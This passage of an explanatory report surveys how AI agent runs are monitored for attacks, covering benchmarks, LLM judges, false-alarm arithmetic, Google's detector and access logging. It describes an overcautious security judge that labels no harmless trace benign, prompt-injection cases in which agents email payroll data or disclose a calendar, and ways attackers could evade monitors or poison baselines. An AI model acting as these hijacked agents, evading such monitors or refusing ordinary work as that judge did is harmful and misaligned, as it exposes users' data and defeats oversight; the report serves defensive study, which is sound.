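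Zavrak's classifiers did worse on a second benchmark, *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Li, Luo and colleagues used language models to simulate 1,000 runs with tools from a pool of 2,084, and people checked all the labels. They built safe and unsafe versions from the same scenario, so the subject of a run reveals little about its label. A safe run may contain a planted instruction that the agent resisted, and some unsafe runs involve only the agent's own mistake, with no attacker. The classifier that did best on this benchmark, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.784. It found 61.3 percent of the unsafe runs and flagged 21.1 percent of the safe ones.

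ATBench is also hard for large language models. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 found 87.1 percent of the unsafe runs with a precision of 68.5 percent, so it also flagged about 40 percent of the safe ones. This is only loosely comparable with the random forest's result, because the random forest was trained on other ATBench runs. Both results suggest that a detector needs to judge whether the agent acted properly, which is harder than recognising suspicious text.

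### Tests on production traffic

Zavrak left tests on records of real attacks for future work. Other studies from 2026 only partly fill this gap. *AgentTracer* (2026) used five months of logs from OpenAI's coding agent Codex to approximate a long-running industrial deployment, which the paper describes as difficult to reproduce. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex*, adapted ATBench to two widely used agents but generated the runs with ATBench's original method. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a detector partly on deployment data, but it uses the model's internal activations to detect users who misuse the model for hacking, not agents that an attacker has hijacked. These studies do not establish how often a classifier like Zavrak's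 would miss attacks or raise false alarms in a company's live traffic.

### The two supplier reports

Metadata would hardly distinguish the two supplier runs. The tool names are the same, the hashes would differ between any two reports on different suppliers, and the length of a result is as weak a signal as a token count. A company that protects privacy by keeping only metadata would therefore have little chance of finding the attack this way.

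When the text of tool calls is included, the attacked run resembles the attacks GraphSAGE found most often, those on both arguments and results, so a classifier trained on similar examples might flag it. The classifier would have to rely on the payroll data and the outside address, because the hidden instructions were in the manager's attachment and not in any tool result. It could use the address only if the address appeared in the first 512 characters of the email call's arguments.

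A more cautious attacker could leave the supplier query alone and change only the recipient. Every result would then match the harmless run, and only one argument would differ. GraphSAGE usually missed this kind of change. A simple rule that compares the recipient's address with the company's domain would be more reliable in that case.

The personnel director's salary report creates the opposite problem, because its pooled embeddings would be almost identical to those of the attacked run. The classifier would probably miss the attack if its training data labelled past salary reports harmless, and it might flag the next legitimate report if the data contained none. More examples would not solve this, because the classifier's input includes neither the user's request nor the director's permission to see salaries. A developer could add that permission to the input, but the survey *Log Analysis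 for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that agent logs record permissions less consistently than inputs and results.

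## Using language models to judge traces, and the problem of false alarms

Unlike Zavrak's classifiers, a language model can take the user's request and permissions into account, because it reads them as ordinary text. A developer gives it the agent's task, a policy and the trace, and it returns a verdict with reasons:

(*v*, *e*) = *J*(*G*, *R*, *P*),

where *J* is the judging model, *G* the task, *R* the policy, *P* the run, *v* the verdict and *e* the explanation.

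For the supplier report, *G* is the manager's request for a report on one supplier. *R* might include the rules that only the personnel department may ask for salaries, and that a report goes to the person who requested it unless that person names someone else. *P* lists each step with its agent, tool, arguments and result. A competent judge would flag the attacked run because the data agent read a payroll table that the manager never mentioned and the delivery agent emailed an address that the manager never gave. Under the same policy, it would accept the personnel director's salary report to the accountants if the developer had added the requester's name and role to the trace, because it could not otherwise determine who was entitled to see salaries.

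### Checking agents, messages and whole paths

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) splits the judging into three levels. It represents a run as a directed graph whose nodes are agents and tools and whose edges are messages and tool calls. Each edge is timestamped and includes the text sent along it, so the graph keeps the order and direction that Zavrak's graphs lose.

Before the agents start work, SentinelAgent uses their configuration to build a graph of all permitted interactions. A language model then drafts a list of normal and abnormal behaviours for each agent. The model infers risky paths from each agent's tools and permissions, because treating every unpredicted path as an attack would raise many false alarms. Security experts correct the draft and add the company's own rules, such as a limit on which agents the orchestrator may call in certain situations.

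During a run, an event monitor collects traces through Phoenix, an open-source tracing platform, and adds them to the graph. A behaviour analyser then performs three kinds of checks.

| Part of the graph | What SentinelAgent looks for | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Node | An agent or tool that departs from its role | Granite Guardian, an IBM model that detects attempts to bypass safety rules and invented function calls |
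| Edge | A message that carries injected instructions | LlamaFirewall, a toolkit that checks whether a conversation still fits its purpose |
| Path | A sequence of interactions that matches a known attack | Comparison with a library of attack paths |

If a path matches, the analyser looks for earlier warnings along it and repeats the node and edge checks at a stricter setting. If it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the case to a person. A third module, the risk responder, sends the alert, traces the problem to where it entered the system and suggests a fix, such as narrower permissions.

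The SentinelAgent paper describes tests of this on two systems. One was an email assistant whose three agents classify messages, summarise them and reply. In one attack, a fake personnel notice got the assistant to forward a malicious link to another address. In another, a stranger asked what the user was doing, and the assistant checked the calendar and disclosed a family dinner. Both attacks followed the same path through the graph as an ordinary automatic reply, so SentinelAgent had to detect them from the text. The supplier report poses the same difficulty.

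The other system was Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft. A user asked it to process a file. According to the file's text, an agent could read the file only by running it as a program. The agents ran it, and the program uploaded a file from the user's computer to an outside server.

SentinelAgent detected all three attacks. But He and colleagues created the attack traces themselves and had already listed the matching attack paths, and they report neither recall nor a false positive rate. The false positive rate matters in cases like the calendar attack, because a colleague who asks when the user is free causes the same calls as the stranger did. A judge strict enough to catch every disclosure could also flag many harmless replies.

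In the supplier report, SentinelAgent has its best chance to catch the problem when the coordinator messages the data agent to include payroll data. An edge check could compare that message with the manager's request and raise an alert before the email goes out, if the check finishes in time.

### Training a model to find the faulty step

An alert about a whole run still leaves an investigator to find where it went wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, a different group from the one behind TraceAegis, trained a small language model to name the step. They write a run as

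*T* = {*I*, (*r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁), …, (*r*ₙ, *a*ₙ, *o*ₙ)},

where *I* is the user's instruction and *r* is the agent's written reasoning before each action *a* and observation *o*. The model returns a verdict, normal or anomalous, and the number of the first faulty step.

Training it required thousands of faulty runs with the fault marked. The researchers took 34,436 sound runs from AgentBank, a public collection of agent tasks, and altered one step in each. A language model then wrote the rest of the run to follow from the altered step. The researchers already knew which step they had altered, so nobody had to label it by hand. This produced 31,742 usable faulty runs, which they paired with the originals to make a balanced set of 63,484. About a third of the faults make the task fail, a third add needless steps, and a third have the agent carry on when the task is already finished or impossible.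 Human reviewers checked 500 examples and agreed with the labeled type of fault in 96.2 percent of cases and with its labeled position in 94.5 percent.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, before this training | 79.1% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD (Qwen3-4B after training) | 82.9% | 82.5% | 53.8% |

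Training improved the model's ability to find the faulty step far more than it improved detection. A step counts as identified only if the model gives its exact number and a description that resembles the true one. Liu and colleagues required the description because scores based on the number alone had reached about 71.5 percent, often through guessing. Their test of resemblance is lenient, requiring a character similarity of only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but TrajAD still failed it in nearly half of the cases.

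The detection scores may also partly reflect how the researchers made the data. In a faulty run, a language model wrote everything after the altered step, while the normal run came unchanged from AgentBank. TrajAD could therefore have learned to detect the change of writer. One experiment rules out the possibility that it had only memorised the tasks. When the researchers left all tasks in simulated physical settings out of training and then tested on them, the F1 score for detection, averaged over normal and anomalous runs, was 83.1 percent, compared with 83.8 percent after training on those tasks. Identification of the faulty step fell from 52.5 to 38.3 percent. But the same procedure produced the faults in the new tasks, so any trace of the second writer would have remained.

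TrajAD is designed to run at regular intervals during a task, so that an agent can return to the state before an error and try again. An agent can undo a draft or a file copy this way, but not a sent email. TrajAD's three kinds of fault also don't include attacks. In the attacked supplier report, the agents carry out the planted instructions without errors or wasted steps. TrajAD might flag the payroll query because it does not fit the manager's request, but Liu and colleagues did not test it on such cases.

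### A judge that found no trace harmless

A model trained on a lot of information about attacks can still judge traces badly. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2025) started from Foundation-Sec-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model built for security work. The training data combined 45,825 examples from 18 datasets with 35,026 synthetic traces generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two short rounds of further training followed. The first used 111 examples based on the OWASP agentic list and a similar guide from Microsoft, and the second used 30 adversarial examples aimed at remaining weaknesses.

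On 70 multiple-choice questions about security, the original model answered 30 correctly and the trained one 52, or 74.3 percent. On the 20 questions about agents, the score rose from 8 to 14. Del Rosario then gave the trained model 30 hand-labeled workflow traces, half of them from attacked workflows, and asked for one of three verdicts on each. The counts follow the paper's note on scoring "suspicious" answers.

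| Actual kind of trace | Called benign | Called suspicious | Called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Attacked | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The model classified 9 of the 30 traces correctly, while a program that labelled every trace "malicious" would have classified 15 correctly. The model never labelled a trace "benign", and it labelled a slightly larger share of the harmless traces "malicious" than of the attacked ones. It labelled harmless and attacked traces "suspicious" almost equally often, though Del Rosario regards those verdicts as a sign of nuanced judgement.

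One harmless trace consisted of `query_database`, `generate_pdf` and `email_report`, the same three tools as in the supplier report. The model labeled it data exfiltration. It also labeled a routine check of disk space as an attempt to exhaust resources, and an ordinary software build as privilege escalation. Yet when an agent read a machine's list of user accounts and sent it to `attacker.com`, the model labeled the trace only "suspicious". The explanations used the right vocabulary, so an analyst who didn't see the traces could easily have believed them.

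Del Rosario tried to correct the model with a longer prompt. It included a statement that most business workflows are benign, signs of harmless and hostile behaviour, and two worked examples. One example was a report made with the same three tools and emailed to a manager inside the company, labelled "benign". None of the totals changed. Since the model still called no trace benign, it must have misjudged the harmless report again, even though the prompt contained a nearly identical example with the correct answer.

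Del Rosario blames the training data, estimating that 90 percent of it concerned attacks. With few ordinary workflows to learn from, the model came to treat any series of steps as a threat. This is plausible, but the estimate does not match the published contents of the collection, where datasets on helpfulness and factual accuracy supplied 19,059 examples, nearly a quarter of the total. The estimate may be more accurate for the traces alone.

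The training schedule is another possible cause. The main round had 1,500 steps of eight examples each, so it used only about 12,000 of the 80,851 examples. The last round had 500 steps on 30 adversarial examples. At the same batch size, that would have repeated each example more than 130 times, which could have biased the model towards labelling traces as malicious. The failure of the longer prompt doesn't distinguish between these causes. Del Rosario's proposed next version, with 80,000 harmless and 80,000 malicious traces, would be a better test.

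Thirty traces give only rough rates. Del Rosario puts the uncertainty in the overall accuracy at plus or minus 18 percentage points. The model called 10 of the 15 harmless traces malicious, and the 95 percent interval for that rate runs from about 42 to 85 percent. The sample is still large enough to show that the model is poor at recognising harmless work. It recognised none of the 15 harmless traces, and if it could recognise even a fifth of such traces, the chance of that result would be 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5 percent.

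Larger models also raise false alarms, as GPT-5.4 did on ATBench without Del Rosario's training. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to test this on its own harmless runs. Del Rosario recommends using the trained model only for monitoring, with a person reviewing its verdicts, and advises against letting it block anything.

### How rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Many test sets contain as many attacked runs as harmless ones. In a company's daily traffic, attacks may be thousands of times rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. If a share π of sessions is attacked and a detector has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, its precision is

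π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

In Zavrak's test on unfamiliar tasks, XGBoost flagged 92.7 percent of attacked sessions (*r*) and 7.1 percent of harmless ones (*f*). At these rates, if attacked and harmless sessions were equally common, 92.9 percent of alarms would be real. If a company instead had 100,000 sessions a day and attackers hijacked 10 of them, the detector would flag about 9 of the 10, along with about 7,100 harmless sessions. Only 0.13 percent of the alarms would be real, or roughly one in 770.

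Nobody could review so many alarms properly. At ten minutes each, a day's alarms would take nearly 1,200 hours to review, a full day's work for about 150 people. Del Rosario hopes that a retrained model would have a false positive rate of 30 to 50 percent, which he considers good enough for production. With the same traffic, a 30 percent rate would produce 30,000 false alarms a day.

For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009 percent, or 9 false alarms in 100,000 sessions. A test would need about 32,000 harmless runs without a false alarm to show a rate this low with 95 percent confidence. Zavrak's tests had about 120 harmless runs each and Del Rosario's had 15, too few to establish such a rate.

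A larger share of alarms is real when a tool looks for common problems. TrajAD's precision and recall on its balanced test set imply a false positive rate of about 17 percent, if both figures refer to the faulty runs. If 5 percent of a company's runs contained a fault of the kind TrajAD was trained on, about one alarm in five would be real. That may be acceptable if the response to an alarm is to repeat a step, but not if it is to start a security investigation.

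### Screening before judging

A company can reduce false alarms by having a second detector examine only the sessions that the first one flags. Suppose a language model judges the 7,109 flagged sessions, keeps 90 percent of the true alarms and rejects 99 percent of the false ones. No study described here has measured these two rates.

| Stage | Attacked sessions | Harmless sessions | Share attacked |
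|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the screen | 9.3 | 7,099 | 0.13% |
| Kept by the judge | 8.3 | 71 | 10.5% |

About 8 true and 71 false alarms remain. At ten minutes each they take 13 hours, which two analysts could manage in a day.

Screening also saves computing time. Del Rosario expects a judge to take 5 to 30 seconds per trace when it works through stored records. Judging all 100,000 sessions would require between 6 and 35 copies of the model running around the clock, while judging only the flagged sessions would require between one and three.

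The gain depends on how well the judge handles the sessions that reach it. The harmless ones are those that looked most like attacks, so a judge that rejects 99 percent of ordinary harmless sessions may reject a much smaller share of these. If it rejected only 90 percent, about 710 false alarms would remain and precision would be near 1 percent. A bad judge can even lower precision: at the rates Del Rosario measured, the trained model would keep 60 percent of the true alarms and 67 percent of the false ones, so precision would fall from 0.13 to 0.12 percent.

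The judge also never receives an attack that the screen missed, so the recall of the whole system is the product of the two recalls, here 0.927 × 0.9, or 83 percent. An operator could set the screen to flag more sessions, but the judge would then have to process more sessions and would pass on more false alarms.

Such losses are hard to measure in live use. Analysts can calculate precision from the alarms they review, but the missed attacks are scattered among nearly 100,000 sessions that raised no alarm. In this example, a random sample of 1,000 of those sessions would have less than a 2 percent chance of containing an attack. To measure recall, a company would have to stage its own attacks and count how many the system finds.

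### Google's layered detector

Google sells a service built in this way. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, reported in September that Agent Anomaly Detection was in private preview. It covers agents that customers build with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and run on its Gemini Enterprise platform. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

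1. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models scan the traffic for unusual sessions.
2. A language model analyses the sessions they flag and gives a verdict with an explanation in ordinary language.
3. A closer analysis examines individual tool calls, their parameters and the state of the run.

Each finding includes a severity and recommended actions and appears in Google's security console beside the company's other alerts. The detectors cover four categories from OWASP's agentic list (tool misuse, privilege abuse, cascading failures and rogue agents) as well as resource exhaustion. Google places indirect prompt injection under tool misuse. The service can also flag sessions that break no explicit rule, such as one where a user has an agent list an entire inventory page by page.

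The base-rate arithmetic explains the order of the layers. Having a language model read every session would be slow and expensive, while the statistical layer alone would probably raise too many false alarms. But the attacked run of the supplier report uses the usual tools in the usual order and takes the usual time. If the statistical layer looks only at features like these, it will pass the run as normal and the language model will never read it. The statistical layer could do better if it also compared recipients' addresses, but Google Cloud does not list the features this layer uses.

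The service requires the customer to record prompts and responses and to let Google's scanners read the stored logs, so a company that keeps only metadata for privacy reasons cannot use it. The service's list omits agents that don't meet the technical requirements, including any agent with tracing switched off. The label "monitored" can mislead, because the service applies it to every eligible agent it discovers but analyses an agent's traces only after the customer enables the analysis.

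These checks all run after the event so that they don't slow the agents down. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills*, reported in December that one of the detectors runs about two minutes behind the conversation. With the same delay, an alert about the supplier report would arrive well after the email, which is sent 15 seconds into the run.

Google has published no recall or false positive rate for the service as a whole. The only figures concern that December addition, Token Misuse, which looks for users who make an assistant produce needless text. In simulated reviews of legal documents, it raised the share of deliberately wasteful sessions that Google caught from 29 to 76 percent, without adding false alarms in demanding but legitimate work. These results don't show how many false alarms the service already raised, and simulated legal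 reviews are a poor guide to how well it detects injected instructions or stolen data.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, described another Google feature, a judge model in preview since November that can stop a call before it runs if it breaks a company's rules. The judge could in principle prevent the payroll email, but its false alarms would interrupt people's work. If it wrongly blocked a call in 7.1 percent of harmless sessions, the company in the example would have about 7,100 interrupted sessions a day.

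### Hostile text in the trace

A judging model reads some of the same text that misled the agent, and that text may mislead the judge too. The captured content includes the hidden instructions in the supplier's document, which the judge needs to establish where the outside address came from. He et al. acknowledge that SentinelAgent's language model may be vulnerable to hostile inputs, but they assume in their threat model that SentinelAgent itself remains uncompromised. Their case studies therefore do not test what happens when an attacker tries to influence the monitor.

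This risk is greater when the judge can dismiss alarms. In the two-stage example, the judge keeps 90 percent of true alarms, but that average is a poor guide to what happens when an attacker who knows about the judge tries to make it dismiss a particular session. SentinelAgent offers some protection because a person reviews a suspicious path when the models find nothing wrong with it. A company could treat alerts from its fixed rules in the same way. If a rule detects a payroll query followed by an email to an outside address, the judge could add its assessment to the alert without being able to close it.

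## Finding unusual access across users, agents and data

A rule that flags payroll queries followed by outside emails would raise an alert for both the attacked supplier report and the personnel director's legitimate salary report. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs six facts about each access: the user who asked, the agent that acted, the credential it used, the permission behind that credential, the resource it reached and the amount of data returned. Usually no single system records all six. The table shows where an investigator could look for them after the payroll query in the attacked run, assuming the query returned 400 rows.

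| Fact | In the attacked run | Usual place to find it |
|---|---|---|
| User who asked | The manager | The application's sign-in record |
| Agent that acted | The data agent, on the coordinator's instructions | The trace |
| Credential used | The data agent's database account | The database's access log |
| Permission granted | Read the supplier and payroll tables | The database's permission settings |
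| Resource touched | The payroll table | The access log, and the trace if it includes arguments |
| Amount returned | 400 rows | The access log, if the database counts rows |

Investigators can easily get an agent's past permissions wrong because many systems store only the current settings. If an administrator removes the data agent's access to payroll in October, an investigator who checks the settings in December may conclude that a September query got around the access controls. A dated record of every change prevents this mistake.

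A person's approval can also be misleading evidence. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an approval screen that reads "Update customer record" when the agent is about to change a production database directly. With several agents, the screen may show the first agent's goal but not that a second agent will call a payment service. The log therefore needs to record the text the person saw as well as the fact that they clicked "approve".

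### How a shared account hides who asked

Programs often sign in to databases with a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Suppose the data agent, two other agents and a nightly backup job all use an account called `reports_svc`. After the attacked run, the database's log would show that `reports_svc` read 400 rows of the payroll table at 10:02. The log would identify the credential and the resource, but not which of the four programs sent the query or which person in the company it was acting for.

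A shared account also has more rights than any one task needs. If *P*(*u*) is the set of tables that user *u* may read, an account that serves users *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ needs access to

*P*(*u*₁) ∪ *P*(*u*₂) ∪ … ∪ *P*(*u*ₙ),

which is every table that at least one of them may read. A stricter system would limit a request from user *u* through agent *a* to *P*(*u*) ∩ *P*(*a*), the tables open to both. For the manager's request, that would be the supplier table alone. For the personnel director's, it would include payroll.

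Giving each agent its own identity solves part of the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes a system, announced in April 2026, that gives every agent a cryptographic identifier and ties each of its actions to it. With these identifiers in its log, a company could tell the data agent's query from the backup job's. But the data agent has the same identifier whether it is working for the manager or the personnel director, so the log must also record which user it is working for.

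### Tokens that name the user and the agent

OAuth is a standard that lets a program use someone's account without receiving the password. The program gets a token, which it presents with each request. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, added a way to exchange one token for another as work passes between programs, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693). In the supplier report, it could work as follows:

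1. The manager signs in, and the coordinator receives a token with the manager as its subject.
2. The coordinator sends this token to an authorization server, together with a second token that proves its own identity, and asks for access to the supplier data.
3. The server checks whether the coordinator may act for the manager. If so, it issues a new token that names the manager as subject and the coordinator as actor.
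4. The coordinator passes the new token to the data agent, which makes a similar exchange before it queries the database.

The contents of the final token might include these lines:

```
"sub": "manager-17",
"scope": "suppliers.read",
"act": {
  "sub": "data-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
}
```

The first `sub` is the user. The outer `act` claim identifies the program now acting, and the `act` claim nested inside it identifies the program that acted before. If the database records these fields, its log will contain the whole chain from the manager to the data agent. The authorization server normally signs such a token, so the database can check where the names came from, which it could not do with a user number in the unsigned `baggage` field. The log should store the names or a token identifier but not the token itself, because anyone who copied a token from the log could use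 it until it expired.

The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the manager, so the database cannot tell whether the manager or the data agent made the request. Delegation can also lose information if the data agent skips its exchange and uses the coordinator's token unchanged, because the log will then attribute the query to the coordinator. Under the standard, a service may base its decision only on the user, the token's other top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so a company that wants to refuse requests that came through a certain agent has to enforce this when the authorization server issues the token.

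If the token's scope were `suppliers.read`, the database would refuse the payroll query in the attacked run. The protection is weaker if the personnel director attaches the poisoned document. The director is allowed to read salaries, so if the agents requested payroll access, the server could grant it and every name in the token would be correct. The token records whose authority the agents used, but not whether the director wanted them to read salaries.

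### When an agent lends its rights to someone else

Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission told it to save debugging output under the name of a billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

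The data agent is in the same position if it signs in with its own account. It is allowed to read payroll, but the manager is not. When the coordinator asks for salaries, the database checks only the data agent's rights and allows the query. Unlike the GitHub scenario described by Sotiropoulos, in which the wrong agent held a powerful token, this case involves an agent with the right credential, so a search for misplaced credentials would find nothing.

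Nguyen and colleagues list a related case among 193 threats to multi-agent systems. An attacker exploits the mistakes agents make when they have too many tools, and gets one agent to carry out privileged operations on behalf of another. In tests, single agents with too many tools have made errors in choosing a tool as much as 50 percent of the time, but Nguyen and colleagues inferred the link from such errors to stolen privileges. A language model drafted the list and an expert reviewed it, so it is more useful as a set of cases to test than as evidence of how often the threats occur.

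An investigator can search for possible confused deputies by comparing two sets of permissions. A read of resource *d* deserves attention if

*d* ∈ *P*(*a*) and *d* ∉ *P*(*u*),

that is, if the agent may read the resource but the user may not. The payroll query meets this condition when the manager makes the request and fails it when the director does. Some legitimate work meets it as well. A company might let managers see the average salary in a department but not individual salaries, and the agent has to read the individual figures to calculate the average. In that case the investigator would also have to check what the agent passed on.

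The search depends on the user's identity being in the record. If the log records `reports_svc` and the trace doesn't include the user, nobody can evaluate *P*(*u*).

### Signals of unusual access

Even without a broken permission, some patterns of access are worth investigating. None of them proves an attack.

| Signal | Example | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| A resource the agent never read before | The data agent queries payroll for the first time | The first salary report |
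| Unusual volume | A query returns 40,000 rows instead of the usual 40 | An annual audit |
| Unusual timing | Queries arrive at three on a Sunday morning | A scheduled job |
| Enumeration | An agent requests every page of a list | A stocktake |
| Widening permissions | An agent gains access to a second database during a task | A new duty |
| One user's data in another's session | A manager's session returns the director's files | A folder that both may read |

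The volume and timing of access are easy to measure, but deciding whether they are unusual requires a comparison with similar work. For example, a night-time query is unusual for an agent that answers employees' questions but normal for one that prepares a report before the office opens. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC05-BP02 Implement distributed tracing for agent interactions* suggests searching for traces with an abnormally high number of tool calls, calls to services that an agent does not normally use, and activity in unexpected geographic regions.

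An agent's access can widen without anyone changing a setting. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a user who says "Show me customer data" and then asks about quarterly revenue. An agent that carries the earlier context forward may join the customer table to the financial table, although the second question needed only a total. Comparing the tables the agent accessed at each step of the session would show the expansion, but a record of permission changes would not, since the agent may already have been allowed to read both tables.

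Data that crosses between users can leave even less in the database's log. Suppose the data agent saves the results of the director's salary query in a memory that all its sessions share, then uses them to answer the manager. The database logs only the authorized read for the director, because the disclosure to the manager happens inside the agent. To find it, a security team would need a span for the memory lookup that identifies both the current user and the user whose session created the entry.

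### An inventory read page by page

Pogorelec recounts Google's example of behaviour that is suspicious but breaks no rule. An agent has a tool called `list_inventory`, and a user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls the tool repeatedly with a different offset, the number of items to skip, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Every call succeeds, and the user may be allowed to see each item.

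For a catalogue of 12,000 items, the agent would make 120 calls with offsets 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 11,900. Any one of them looks like normal browsing. A detector has to consider the session as a whole, for example by measuring how much of the catalogue it has covered:

*C* = |*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₙ| / *N*,

where *Rᵢ* is the set of items returned by call *i*, and *N* is the number of items in the catalogue. After 60 calls, *C* is 0.5. A regular step between offsets is a clue too, but an attacker can remove it by requesting the pages in random order. That does not change the coverage.

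An attacker with ten user accounts could read 12 pages from each, so that no account covers more than a tenth of the catalogue. Adding up reads by agent rather than by user would show that the whole catalogue had been read, but on a busy day the agent's ordinary customers might also view every item between them. Grouping accounts by network address or similar timing could distinguish the attacker's accounts from ordinary customers, if the company records those details.

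The measure also doesn't reveal motive. A warehouse manager doing a stocktake would produce the same 120 calls as a competitor copying the catalogue. Google is working on a way for customers to define anomalies in ordinary language and check the definitions against past traffic. A company could then exempt stocktakes and see how many other sessions the exemption would have let through.

### Scoring a read against past reads

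A baseline can turn "never read before" into a number. Suppose the data agent has made 1,000 reads across a database of 10 tables. It read the supplier table 990 times, other tables 10 times, and payroll never. Dividing each count by 1,000 would give payroll a probability of zero, as if the agent could never read it. A common correction adds one to every count:

*P*(*d*) = (*n*(*d*) + 1) / (*n* + *K*),

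where *n*(*d*) is the number of past reads of table *d*, *n* is the total number of reads, and *K* is the number of tables. The surprise of a read is then

*S*(*d*) = −log₂ *P*(*d*),

measured in bits. Each extra bit means that the read is half as probable.

| Table | Past reads | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 990 | 991/1,010 | 0.03 bits |
| A table read ten times | 10 | 11/1,010 | 6.5 bits |
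| A table read once | 1 | 2/1,010 | 9.0 bits |
| Payroll | 0 | 1/1,010 | 10.0 bits |

The second and third rows are alternatives, since the other tables share only ten reads. Payroll scores far above the supplier table but only one bit above a table that the agent read once. Its score also depends on the correction. If the analyst adds 0.1 to each count instead of 1, payroll scores 13.3 bits, so a threshold chosen for one correction does not suit the other.

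The scores also depend on the number of tables. With 1,000 tables and the same reads, the extra counts take up half of the total probability, so the supplier table scores about 1 bit and payroll about 11. The gap between them stays the same, but a threshold of 10.5 bits would flag the payroll read in this database and miss it in the smaller one.

A surprise score does not help with the inventory agent. The agent always calls the same tool on the same catalogue, so each of its 120 calls scores close to zero. A company needs to measure coverage or volume separately.

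A more serious limit is that a legitimate read and an attack can have the same score. In the supplier example, if the personnel director asks for the company's first salary report through the data agent, the payroll read has a probability of 1/1,010 and a surprise of 10 bits. The payroll read in the attacked run has the same values, so no threshold can separate the two.

Separate baselines for each user help somewhat. Suppose the director has made 20 reads through the agent, 15 of them from payroll, and the manager has made 100, none from payroll. The director's next payroll read scores 0.9 bits and the manager's first one scores 6.8. But each user's baseline has less data behind it than a shared one. For a new employee with no history, each of the ten tables has a probability of one in ten, so a first payroll read scores only 3.3 bits, less than the manager's, even though the company knows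 less about how the new employee works.

The baseline also changes as the agent works. If the company adds the read from the attack to the baseline, the next payroll read scores 9.0 bits. After 50 unnoticed payroll reads, the score falls to 4.4 bits. A patient attacker could start with small queries and wait until payroll reads look routine. The company can prevent this by adding reads of sensitive tables to the baseline only after review.

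To separate the director's first report from the attack, the company has to check authorisation and purpose as well.

| Payroll read | Surprise | May the user read payroll? | Does the request call for it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director's first salary report | 10 bits | Yes | Yes | Record it |
| Manager's attacked supplier report | 10 bits | No | No | Refuse it and investigate |
| Director's supplier report with a poisoned document | 10 bits | Yes | No | Hold it and ask the director |

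A program can check the user's permission, but checking the purpose requires the text of the director's request, kept separate from the attachment's text, and often a judgement by a person or a language model. The surprise score is still useful for choosing the few reads that get this slower check, because when attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate produces far more alarms than analysts can review.

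### Comparing the trace with the database's own log

A trace contains the reads that the agents' software reported, while the database's access log contains the reads that the database carried out, whichever program requested them. By joining the two, an investigator can get the user and the task from the trace and independent evidence of the access from the log.

Matching a trace to a database or web service log requires a value that appears in both. Some database libraries can attach the trace identifier to a query as a comment, and a web service can log the identifier from the request's header. AWS recommends adding a correlation ID, which the application creates and includes in every message. This ID stays the same even if a queue causes the tracing system to start a new trace. Without either value, the investigator has to match entries by account, time and query text.

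| In the trace | In the database's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Read of the supplier table | The same read | The two records support each other |
| Nothing | Read of the payroll table | A program without tracing used the account; the trace was lost; someone stole the credential |
| Read of the supplier table | Nothing | The agent used a saved copy; the call failed before it reached the database; the log is incomplete |
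| Read of the supplier table | Read of the supplier and payroll tables | The tool changed the query; the software recorded the request before adding to it |
| 40 rows returned | 40,000 rows returned | The tool filtered the result; the tool kept or sent away data that it did not report |

A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove a security problem. The second row of explanations is the most urgent to check, because a thief who uses a stolen credential directly will never appear in the agent's trace. But a missing trace is a useful signal only if traces are nearly complete. A company that keeps 1 percent of its traces will find no trace for about 99 percent of ordinary database reads, and reads made with a stolen credential would be lost among them. AWS advises recording every trace for security-critical operations and sampling only routine ones.

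Shared accounts also weaken the comparison. If the backup job uses `reports_svc` and has no tracing, its nightly reads will all appear in the log without a matching trace. If the job had its own account, the security team could exclude those reads and examine the rest.

### The theft of Drift's access tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce systems, which hold customer records. The companies had issued the tokens to Drift, Salesloft's chat product, so it could work with those records. According to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*, the attack affected up to 700 Salesloft customers.

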